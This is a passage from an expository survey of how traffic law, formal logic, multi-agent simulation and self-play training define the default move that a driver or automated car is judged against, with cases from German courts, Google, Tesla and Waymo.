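Reliance is harder to apply when both drivers have done something wrong. *Objektive Zurechnung bei Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitungen* (Safferling, 2016) summarizes a criminal case that the higher regional court in Hamm decided in 2015. The defendant, a van driver, approached a junction with traffic lights at 65 km/h or more, where the limit was 50. Another driver, X, came from the left at about 30 km/h. The defendant saw X and assumed that X would stop. They crossed their stop lines at almost the same moment and collided. Nobody could establish which driver had run a red light, so the trial court assumed in the defendant's favour that X had.

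The Hamm court compared the van's speed with the speed limit, starting from the moment X crossed the stop line. By then the van driver had to brake to avoid a collision. At 50 km/h, the van would have reached the collision point 0.7 seconds later. X would have been 6 metres farther on, and the vehicles would not have touched.

That was enough to connect the speeding with the crash. The Texas court refused to connect the two for Ali's truck, but under the Hamm court's test, arriving too early is one of the dangers that speed limits exist to prevent. It doesn't matter whether an even faster vehicle would have missed the other one, because the comparison is always with the speed the driver should have kept. The test sensibly starts only when something begins to go wrong, so someone who speeds on the way to a junction but slows to the limit before then has not caused a crash there merely by arriving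 early.

X's default move worked in the van driver's favour. Under German case law, drivers don't have to foresee entirely irrational conduct. The court counted deliberately running a light that has been red for more than a second as such conduct. Because doubts count in favour of the accused, it had to assume that X had done this. On that assumption, the crash was unforeseeable for the van driver, despite the speeding. The court argued from foreseeability and didn't invoke the principle of reliance by name, but its argument also rests on what one driver may expect of another.

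A weak point in the argument is the trial court's finding that the van driver could have recognized that X was going to enter, because the junction was easy to see into and X was not braking just before the line. Such signs would normally end a driver's right to rely on others. The van driver would also fail the Austrian condition, having broken the speed limit. So with the same positions and speeds, the van driver could rely on the default "X will stop" in one court but perhaps not in another.

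A driver is not always excused when someone else crosses on red, either. In *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr* (2018), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) let stand a conviction for negligent killing in a case of reckless speeding, even though the pedestrian who died had crossed on red.

### From statute to formula

A self-driving car can't ask a judge what "substantially impeded" means. Researchers have therefore translated traffic rules into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each moment or within a given time. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) has a short example from the British Highway Code, whose Rule 170 gives priority to people who have already started to cross at a junction:

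□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC))

The box means "always", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Whenever the automated vehicle (AV) sees that a road user (RU) is crossing at the junction (JC), it must give way. The formula is short because it leaves out the hard part, which is how much and how soon the car must slow down to count as giving way.

Rizaldi and Althoff did early work on this problem in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They put parts of the Vienna Convention into higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, covered motorways, drawing on German law, the Convention and court decisions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022),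 in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, then turned to junctions. They point out that mistakes over priority caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents in Germany in 2019, compared with 10.8 per cent for inappropriate speed. (These figures already assume a baseline, because a crash counts as a priority mistake only if somebody should have waited.)

They wrote the junction rules in metric temporal logic, which can express durations. To get from the statute to a formula, they extracted each rule from the legal sources, made it concrete, defined the terms it needs and then combined them. Their sources included court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. In simplified form, the priority rule is

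**G** (the other car has priority ⇒ (**G** (this car does not endanger it) ∨ this car is not in the junction))

where **G** means "at every moment from now on" and ∨ means "or". A car that has to yield may therefore be in the junction only if it doesn't endanger the car with priority.

Maierhofer and colleagues define "has priority" by giving every sign a number for each direction of travel. The car with the higher number goes first. Driving straight on along an ordinary priority road scores 5 and turning off it scores 4. A road without a sign scores 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. If the numbers are equal, the car from the right has priority.

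"Endanger" is harder to express in logic. Maierhofer and colleagues define a conflict area, the part of the junction where the two cars' routes overlap, and measure when each car is inside it.

| What the law protects the priority driver from | How the formula measures it | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from a car that goes first | The priority car reaches the conflict area while the other is there, or within this time afterwards | 1.0 s |
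| Danger from a car that follows too closely | The other car enters the conflict area within this time after the priority car has left | 0.5 s |
| Having to brake | The priority car slows down by at least this much … | 1 m/s² |
| | … while no farther than this behind the other car | 15 m |

The user can change these numbers. Suppose a car crosses a main road and leaves the conflict area 1.2 seconds before a car with priority arrives at 50 km/h without braking. The second car was then about 17 metres away. The crossing car has kept to the rule, but would have broken it if the setting had been 2 seconds.

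### What the numbers change

The formula uses the braking condition to decide whether one car made another brake, without testing a counterfactual. If the priority car decelerates at 1 m/s² within 15 metres, the formula counts the car in front as the cause, even if the priority car's driver slowed down to look for a house number. It implicitly treats not braking as the priority driver's default, much like the constant-velocity baseline.

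The condition can also miss what the law forbids. Suppose a car pulls out and blocks the lane 40 metres ahead of a driver with priority, who is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 5 m/s². The driver stops after about 19 metres, about 21 metres short of the obstruction. Because the driver never braked within 15 metres or reached the conflict area, there is no breach under the formula. Under the Convention, however, the car that pulled out did not give way, because it forced another driver to brake abruptly. A condition based on how hard the driver had to brake, at any distance, would be closer to the treaty.

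In other cases the formula is more favourable to the driver with priority than Mobileye's RSS model is. In the earlier stop-sign crash, the driver with priority could be solely responsible under RSS, depending on the braking setting. Under the formula, the driver who pulled out has broken the priority rule regardless of that setting, because both cars were in the conflict area at once.

The five junction rules that Maierhofer and colleagues set out omit the German duty to give up priority when the situation requires it, so the driver with priority has broken none of them. This gives that driver a simpler default than the statute does. The rules also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, signals from police officers, and how a driver behaves on the way to the junction. A driver who rushes up to a give-way line and stops at the last moment therefore complies with these rules, but not with the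 duty to show in good time that they will wait.

The statute and the formula also differ in timing. Under the statute, drivers may go on only if they *can see* that nobody will be endangered, whereas the formula depends on what happens in the following second. A driver who pulls out blind and is lucky has done nothing wrong by the formula, so it is better suited to analyzing recordings than to judging drivers. A car planning its next move has to predict what other drivers will do in that second, and Esterle and colleagues give this uncertainty as the reason right of way is hard to formalize.

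### How often drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against drone recordings of two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all drivers respected the priority rule, and almost all gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. At least at these two junctions, these legal rules are therefore also a good forecast of what drivers do. The result includes many cars that never met anyone with priority, because an "if … then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is not met.

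The same effect matters more for stop signs. About 90 per cent of vehicles counted as complying with the stop rule, but most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign, so more than 20 per cent of those that did must have broken the rule. Many rolled slowly past the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it.

Here too the number depends on the settings. To comply, a car had to stand still for three seconds with the line no more than a metre ahead. The German code requires a stop, and a driver who halts completely for two seconds would probably satisfy most police officers, but fails the formula along with drivers who never stopped. A shorter minimum time would separate these two groups and show how customary rolling through has become.

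Maierhofer and colleagues also applied the rules to simulated junctions with traffic lights, where the vehicles behaved at random. About 18 per cent of the vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. This is little evidence about real drivers, but it shows that a small error can easily count as a violation when a rule is precise.

### When two rules conflict

A baseline made of several rules can require a driver to do two incompatible things. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a way to find such conflicts in advance. It models each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached, and runs the automata side by side to show which rules may clash.

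When traffic rules conflict, somebody has to decide which one takes precedence. The Vienna Convention already ranks some of them. Signs override other traffic rules, lights override priority signs, and the directions of a police officer controlling traffic override all of these. If a driver faces both a green light and a give-way sign, the default is to go, but if the lights fail, the default is to wait.

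Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) generalized the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks*. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a possible path violates it, and designers rank the rules by importance. The car chooses the path that does better on the more important rule and uses less important rules only to break ties. Designers may leave some rules unranked against each other.

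For example, a car in the left lane hears an ambulance behind it, and a solid line separates it from the right lane. If letting the ambulance through ranks above respecting the line, the default is to cross, and a car that stays put holds up the ambulance. If the ranking is reversed, the default is to stay, and the ambulance has to wait because of the line. If the two rules are unranked, either move is acceptable and there is no single default to compare the car with. A drawback of strict ranking is that a slight improvement on a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one, however serious, unless the designers build in a tolerance.

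### The siren that changes everyone's default

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated nearly the same choice. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about the observations it prefers, while keeping uncertainty low. The simulated car prefers to reach the right lane, weakly in normal traffic and strongly in an emergency. It always prefers not to be honked at, and it expects other drivers to honk if it crosses a solid line. A siren is its imperfect evidence of an emergency, because it expects to hear one in only 87.5 per cent of emergencies and sometimes when there is no emergency.

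| Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | No | Stayed in its lane |
| Solid | Yes | Crossed, and other drivers honked |
| Dashed | No | Crossed, with low confidence |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |

In three further runs, the line changed from solid to dashed partway through. The car waited for the dashed line when there was no emergency but crossed early when there was one. When the emergency began partway through, the car waited a little longer before crossing. The car's confidence is deliberately kept low in normal traffic, because a car that was certain there was no emergency would respond too slowly to a siren.

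The exception works because Constant and colleagues wrote it into the preferences, using values they chose to illustrate the method. The simulation therefore shows one way to build in a ranking, but gives no evidence that the ranking is right. The other drivers honk at a car crossing the solid line whether or not there is an emergency. They judge it by the rule about the line, while the car follows the rule about the ambulance. If one of them had to brake, that driver would probably say the car had cut in, which would be right if the baseline is the rule about the line but wrong if it is the rule about the ambulance.

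Under German law, part of this duty begins before an emergency vehicle approaches. On motorways and larger roads outside towns, drivers must leave a free lane for emergency vehicles as soon as traffic slows to walking pace or stops. A driver in a jam who waits for the siren before moving aside has already departed from the default and may have blocked the ambulance.

Constant and colleagues suggest that a car could learn its preferences from how often people do things. Their example is crossing on a red light when nobody is around, which they think people in France do more readily than people in Germany. A car trained this way would fit in better locally, but its default moves would come from custom, even where both countries have the same written rule.

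## Junction rules generated or learned in simulation

A computer can find default moves by trial and error, so people don't have to write them by hand. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied social laws for artificial agents, which are restrictions that keep agents out of each other's way if they all accept them. Their approach works out the laws before any agent starts to move. This requires a full description of every possible situation, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Later researchers let the cars start driving and added rules whenever something went wrong.

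### A new rule after a collision

Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, tried this at a simulated junction with a program called IRON. Two roads with a lane in each direction cross on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. At each time step, a car moves one cell or stops, and it can see only three cells: to its left, in front and to its right. IRON starts without any rules and builds them up in four steps:

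1. It monitors the junction for collisions and compares each one with the scene a step earlier.
2. It proposes a rule that would have prevented the collision, such as "stop if a car on your left is heading to your right".
3. It sends the rule to all the cars, which break it at random some of the time, and records what happens when they obey and when they don't.
4. It drops rules that do badly and merges rules that do well and differ only in a detail.

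Each rule has two scores. If cars obeyed it *s* times safely and *c* times with a collision, its *effectiveness* is *s*/(*s* + 5*c*). If they broke it *h* times with a collision and *u* times harmlessly, its *necessity* is 2*h*/(2*h* + *u*). For example, if cars obeyed a rule 20 times with one collision and broke it ten times with four collisions, its effectiveness is 19/24, or 0.79, and its necessity is 8/14, or 0.57. IRON keeps running averages of both scores and drops a rule if either stays below about 0.2.

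The necessity score is a statistical version of the counterfactual test, since it depends on what happens when cars don't make the default move. IRON therefore needs some cars to break the rules, because it couldn't detect that a rule was unnecessary if every car always followed it. When several rules apply in a collision, IRON can't assign responsibility to one of them, so it counts the collision for all of them.

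In 100 runs where cars broke the rules 30 per cent of the time, IRON always settled on a set of rules that prevented collisions among cars that obeyed them. In one typical run, it tried 16 rules and ended with four.

| Stop if … | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on the left is heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| cars on the left and in front are both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| cars in front and on the right are both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
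| a car in front is heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The first rule gives priority to traffic from the left, the opposite of the German rule for junctions without signs. If two cars meet at such a junction and the one on the right drives on, it makes its default move under the German rule but breaks IRON's. The last rule has a low necessity score because driving close behind another car usually does no harm. Morales and colleagues call such rules preventive.

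Under these four rules, cars took 27 steps on average to reach their destinations, compared with 46 under traffic lights and 19 with no stops. The lights were a weak baseline because they let only one of the four approaches go at a time. IRON always found a stable set of rules when cars broke them up to half the time. It succeeded less often above that level and never above 80 per cent.

A longer paper by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, reports that IRON needs 30 to 70 per cent fewer rules than an earlier method. IRON can merge separate rules about ambulances, police cars and fire engines into one about emergency vehicles, but only after each has proved effective. The researchers don't simply tell the cars which outcomes to avoid because, they explain, several sets of rules might prevent the same collisions, and the cars would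 then have to agree on one, perhaps without time to communicate.

Rules must also let traffic move as well as prevent collisions. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives the example of one rule to stop for cars on the left and another to stop for cars on the right, which together prevent a collision but leave nobody able to move. Drivers must also want to follow the rules, since IRON's rules carry no penalties. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) addressed this by letting rules compete in simulated traffic and discarding the unsuccessful ones until it was rational for each car to obey the set that remained.

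### Why training alone can teach the wrong convention

IRON's 100 runs ended in about 20 different sets of rules, all of which worked. In game theory, a convention is one of several such equilibria, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, because anyone who drives on the opposite side from everyone else will soon crash. A car that trains only with copies of itself can settle on either, whatever people do on the roads it will later use.

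Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) demonstrated this in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* with groups of ten agents on a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Agents did well in their own group but earned less after moving to a group with the other convention. An agent that moves drives just as it did before and does nothing wrong by its old group's baseline, but by the new group's baseline it is on the wrong side of the road and makes everyone else swerve.

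Their remedy is to show the agent a few recorded actions from the group it will join. During training, the agent maximizes

ordinary reward + *λ* Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action *a* in situation *s*, the sum covers all the recordings, and *λ* sets how much they count. Twenty recorded actions, two from each member of the group, were enough to steer training to the right convention. An agent that only copied the recordings did badly with so few. The recordings can be few because they only have to pick out one convention, while practice in the simulator teaches the agent how to drive.

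The method can also teach conventions that agents rarely discover on their own. In another game, two agents earned 5 points each if they reached a stag together, and 1 point for a plant that either could collect alone. Agents trained in the ordinary way never learned to hunt together, because early in training a partner seldom turned up, but agents that had seen examples of joint hunting often did. Letting in one car at a time where a lane ends may be a similar custom, since it benefits a driver only if others do the same.

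Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group already has a stable convention, as their groups of trained agents did. Real drivers at a stop sign behave less uniformly. If some stop and others roll through, 20 observations of the junction could suggest either convention.

### Rules that emerge from the wish to arrive

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained their simulated cars without recordings. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for a crash, with small penalties for slow or jerky driving. If two cars collided, both lost the same amount, because the reward did not take into account who was responsible.

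At a junction copied from a real one, the car that arrived first came to leave first about 85 per cent of the time. This resembles the custom at American junctions where every approach has a stop sign. It is a poor match for a junction with a main road, where a car with priority may arrive second and still go first. Pal and colleagues would count that as a failure to respect the right of way. (Their printed formula also names the wrong offender: the car that arrived first and left later, rather than the one that went ahead of it.)

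The cars received the state of each traffic light as a number with no fixed meaning, and the researchers worked out afterwards which number the cars treated as red. A lone car did not need to obey the lights. Cars obeyed more often when traffic was denser or their sensors were less reliable, presumably because they could no longer rely on seeing a gap. Lanes emerged in a similar way, though very poor sensors prevented the cars from learning them properly.

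On a one-way road, the faster simulated cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left. A slow driver in the left lane would be in the expected place there, but would hold up traffic in Germany, where drivers overtake on the left. Both arrangements let fast cars pass slow ones, so the reward did not favor the human convention.

### Who yields after years of self-play

Self-play, in which copies of one program train by driving among themselves, has since grown enormously. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The cars learned to merge alternately where lanes joined and to coordinate at junctions without signals. However, the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs,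 so people had written those defaults by hand.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with no penalty for failing to yield. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if both held their speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car yielded in 37 encounters (59 per cent) and the side-road car in 26 (41 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome in one encounter, where the side-road car now yielded although it hadn't before.

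The side-road car made the other car give way in those 37 encounters if they are judged by the usual priority rule, but each car may have done just what the other expected under the convention they had learned. The constant-velocity baseline is unusable here because the two cars collide in it.

The reward may even favour the car without priority, because the penalty for a collision grew with a car's own speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s lost two and a half times as much as a stationary one with the same settings, so the faster car had more reason to avoid a crash. On real roads, the faster car is often the one with priority. Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer, since theirs were about a tenth the size of the one Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained. Larger networks might make the cars more consistent, but the cars would still have no reason to prefer the human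 convention if both conventions earned the same reward.

For pedestrians and stop signs, the proportion of cars that behaved properly depends on what counts as proper:

| Situation | Stricter default | More lenient default |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walking over a crossing (64 encounters) | Stop before the crossing: 14% did | Don't drive in front of the pedestrian: 85% complied |
| Violations at stop signs in a standard test (117 cases) | Stop at the sign: all 117 failed | Yield if someone is coming: only 14% were dangerous failures |

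In the first row, most cars drove over the crossing just behind the pedestrian. Sisask and colleagues count this as yielding, though the pedestrian might well have preferred the car to stop. Cars stopped for pedestrians still waiting at the kerb 39 per cent of the time. In the second row, most cars had nobody to yield to, and another 24 per cent stopped for someone but in the wrong place.

A written default can also fail if the reward describes it badly. The cars lost points for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so some drove around it through the oncoming lane. A penalty for failing to yield would be even harder to write, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to tell whether a car has yielded at a line.

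The alternative is again to learn from people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards cars for resembling a large model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, needed only a small network trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, penalising it for straying too far from what the first would do.

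Without the human data, the cars drove very fast and went through narrow gaps. With it, they kept larger distances, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions, and their trips took 64 time steps instead of 38. The evidence about yielding comes from watching examples, not from counting who gave way to whom, so it is less precise than the Tartu test and doesn't establish that the cars learned to yield to the correct driver.

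### Which collisions count against the tested car

Benchmarks for self-driving programs need a default move for the other cars as well as for the one they test. In one common set-up, the other cars repeat the movements of recorded drivers. If the tested car brakes where the original driver didn't, the car behind may drive into it. In another set-up, the other cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. These cars follow the centre of their lane in the nuPlan benchmark and the recorded drivers' paths in the Waymax simulator. The formula deals with following another vehicle, so it can't determine who should go first at a junction.

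Blaming the tested car for every crash would be unfair if the other cars can't avoid it, so benchmarks such as nuPlan and NAVSIM separate at-fault collisions from the rest. Cornelisse and colleagues use a rule adapted from NAVSIM, which counts a collision as at-fault if the other vehicle is in front of the tested car at impact and the tested car is moving towards it. Collisions where another car hits the tested car from behind or from the side usually don't count as at-fault.

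The choice of rule affects which program looks better. These are the collision rates for the programs that Cornelisse and colleagues tested among recorded drivers:

| Human driving used in training | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The program with no human data has fewer collisions than the one with ten minutes of human data, but more at-fault collisions. The at-fault difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. Almost two thirds of the ten-minute program's collisions are not its fault under the rule, compared with less than a quarter for the program with no human data. A likely reason is that a slower car gets hit from behind more often by recorded cars that can't brake. If so, the at-fault rate is the fairer measure, because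 real drivers would usually slow down.

The rule is less fair at junctions because it uses only the cars' positions and movement. Suppose the tested car has priority and runs into a car that pulls out from a give-way line. The other car is in front, so the tested car is at fault. If the tested car instead pulls out and a car with priority hits it in the side, the other car isn't in front, so the tested car is not at fault, even though it ignored the sign. A priority rule would reverse both verdicts. Without one, a program that often pulled out without priority could get a better at-fault score than one that sometimes failed to brake for cars that did so.

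The rule also does not consider whether the tested car had time to react. Under Mobileye's RSS, a driver who responds properly when someone cuts in too closely is not at fault, but under the NAVSIM-style rule that driver is at fault because the car that cut in is in front. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that recorded cars sometimes cut in so abruptly that the tested car could hardly have avoided them. On the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate of their better programs rose to 2.1–2.8 per cent.

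Collision scores of either kind also do not count conflicts that end without a crash. The cars in Tartu would have had a perfect score in all 63 encounters, including the 37 where the car with priority had to give way. A training reward based on the at-fault rule might even encourage cars to pull out, since they would not be penalized as long as the other car hit them. The equal penalties that Pal and colleagues used avoid this problem but also punish drivers who did nothing wrong.

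People can also review the crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions that their program had in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They blamed 55.6 per cent on unavoidable behaviour by other cars, such as swerving into the tested car, and 41.7 per cent on scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They considered only five both avoidable and their program's fault. Unlike a geometric rule, a reviewer can consider reaction time and priority, but these reviewers were judging their own program.

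They also reviewed its 15 collisions in nuPlan and attributed two of them to other vehicles that broke traffic-light rules. Yet nuPlan's scoring does not penalize the tested car for running red lights and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can raise its score. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting a vehicle. A program that waits at red lights could therefore score higher than one that runs them when tested in CARLA but lower when tested in nuPlan, even if each program drove the same way in both.

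## Google's collision with a bus and Tesla's rolling stops

Companies that put automated cars on real roads also have to choose between custom and written rules. In 2016, a Google car sharing a lane in the customary way hit a bus. Tesla's software later let cars roll through stop signs, as drivers commonly do, but the company withdrew the feature in 2022 after meeting with the US road-safety regulator.

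### A wide lane and some sandbags

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving Lexus cars was travelling along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, and preparing to turn right. The right-hand lane there is wide enough for two cars side by side, so drivers who are turning right keep close to the kerb to let others pass on their left. Google had programmed its cars to do the same, and CIO reported that the company said its car was following the "spirit of the road".

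According to Google's accident report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), sandbags around a drain blocked the Lexus's path along the kerb, so it had to move back towards the middle of the lane. When the light turned green, several cars drove past it, with a bus behind them, according to CBS News' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit a bus*. The Lexus then pulled out at 2 mph (3 km/h) and hit the side of the bus, which was going straight at 15 mph (24 km/h), according to Valvur's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). Nobody was hurt.

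Google said its software and its test driver had both predicted that the bus would let the car in. It supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. The collision happened because the two sides acted on different expectations, either of which would have prevented the crash if both sides had shared it.

### Who constrained whom

The verdict depends on which of these expectations becomes the norm. A third possible norm is that the car should wait until the bus has passed or clearly slowed down.

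| Baseline | Default for the Lexus | Default for the bus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus keeps going | Stay put | Hold its speed | The Lexus constrained the bus |
| The bus yields | Pull out | Slow down or stop | The bus constrained the Lexus |
| The car waits for the bus to pass or slow down | Stay put, since the bus had not slowed | Either | The Lexus constrained the bus |

The first and third baselines give the same result for this crash but different results for others. If the bus had slowed to let the Lexus in, pulling out would still have departed from the first baseline but not from the third. Under the third, then, a driver may accept a courtesy but may not count on it in advance.

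Google accepted "some responsibility" because, it said, "if our car hadn't moved there wouldn't have been a collision". This is the ordinary counterfactual test, with staying put as the default. By the same test, the bus also caused the collision, since there would have been none if it had stopped. None of the three baselines divides responsibility between the car and the bus driver. That would require expecting the car to wait and also expecting the bus driver to slow down for a car that was edging out. The transit agency watched the footage and concluded that its driver was not responsible.

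The timing partly supports the agency. The Lexus struck the flexible joint of the articulated bus, according to Carrier Management (2016). If the joint was about 10 metres behind the front of the bus, the front had passed the point of impact about 1.5 seconds before the collision. At 2 mph the Lexus covers only 1.3 metres in that time, so it could still have stopped after it became obvious that the bus was not yielding. Chris Urmson, who headed the project, said that the Lexus had started moving before the bus began to pass, and that "there was some momentum involved". The order of movement matters because the bus driver may have had a chance to react. The point about momentum is weak, since a car at 2 mph needs about 10 centimetres to stop once its brakes take hold.

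The custom of sharing the lane also affects who seems to have been in the way. The road was painted as one lane, so the bus was coming up behind the Lexus, and drivers normally have to avoid whatever is in front of them. But drivers customarily treated it as two lanes, which meant the Lexus was cutting into the one the bus was using. Google's car had relied on this custom when it moved to the kerb, so it would be hard to defend its move back by appealing to the single painted lane.

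After the collision, Google changed its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles were less likely to yield than other traffic. This prediction was more accurate and probably made the cars safer. The change did not settle whether a bus *ought* to yield, and the software could still predict that a smaller vehicle would yield in the same situation.

### Seven conditions for not stopping

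The Google car expected another driver to follow a custom. Tesla's "rolling stop" feature, which arrived in October 2020 with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, made the car follow one itself. It let cars pass through junctions with a stop sign on every approach without coming to a halt. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

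- The driver had switched the feature on.
- Every approach to the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

The feature went mostly unnoticed for over a year, according to Electrek. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on 20 January to disable it in all 53,822 cars that might have it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. NHTSA explained in its recall notice that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

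Under Tesla's conditions, the car does what many careful people do at an empty junction, and there is a reasonable case for allowing it. A car at 5.6 mph that responds within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 metres. If nobody else is there, the car constrains nobody, so George and colleagues' metric would assign it no responsibility. Under the written rule, however, the roll is a departure from the default even on an empty road.

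When someone else is present, the custom and the rule largely agree. The custom is to roll through if the way is clear, so a driver who rolls into a pedestrian's path has broken both. But the car has to detect whether the way is clear. Two of Tesla's conditions depend on what the car detected, and the exception is most dangerous when the car has missed someone. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect that person, and gives the person more time to notice the car.

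The fourth condition leaves another gap. It covers only *moving* cars, so, read literally, it would not have kept the Tesla from rolling through when another driver had already stopped at a different approach. That driver had arrived first and would expect to go first. The software may have handled this case properly, but the example shows how much a written version of a custom depends on its details, as Maierhofer and colleagues' formulas for traffic law did.

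### Red lights, school zones and school buses

NHTSA has continued to judge automated driving against the written rule. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) reports that the problems included driving straight from a turn-only lane and, again, not stopping completely. In October 2025, the agency began investigating 2.88 million Teslas over red-light violations and lane changes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) cites 58 reports covering 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six of those crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

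Custom offers little defence for driving into cross traffic on red. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Tesla killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that the car's driver-assistance system was on. The custom of rolling through empty junctions can't excuse this crash either, because the car ran the stop sign when someone was coming.

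Speeding is a better test of the argument from custom. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, a matter affecting about 1,000 vehicles. If the surrounding traffic also speeds, Tesla could argue, as Smith did in the Pennsylvania case, that this is normal driving. That argument would be weak near a school, where the limit exists because children may act unpredictably and a faster car hurts them more.

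Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has had trouble with school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could slow down or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked in those vehicles, since most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, though a violation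 leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

The default at a stop sign is to stop and then go when the way looks clear, which is wrong beside a school bus. The cars' behaviour resembles the stop-sign default applied to school buses, although NHTSA has yet to determine the cause.

### How far drivers depart from the rule

An informal rule exists when behaviour that adds to or contradicts the formal rule becomes common at a particular place. In Sweden, as in Germany, drivers must yield to traffic from the right where neither road has priority. In one study, 1,276 Swedish drivers said how often they would yield in ten imagined encounters of this kind. Their answers depended heavily on which direction the other car came from, but also on the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour, neither of which is part of the rule.

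The drivers fell into four groups: those who rarely yielded, those who always did, those who mostly followed the rule, and those whose behaviour changed from junction to junction. Custom therefore provided no single baseline. Two drivers who rarely yield will be on course to collide, and two who always yield will both wait, so these habits fail George and colleagues' consistency test unless drivers with compatible habits happen to meet. The drivers reported what they thought they would do, which may be more orderly than what they actually do.

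In observations of real junctions, drivers also broke the priority rule more often where they had to yield to the right than where signs marked one road as the main road. Part of the explanation was a "psychological right of way", a driver's sense of having priority because the road or the situation suggests it. A driver on the wider road may honestly believe that the car from the right pushed in, although under the formal rule the driver on the wider road did.

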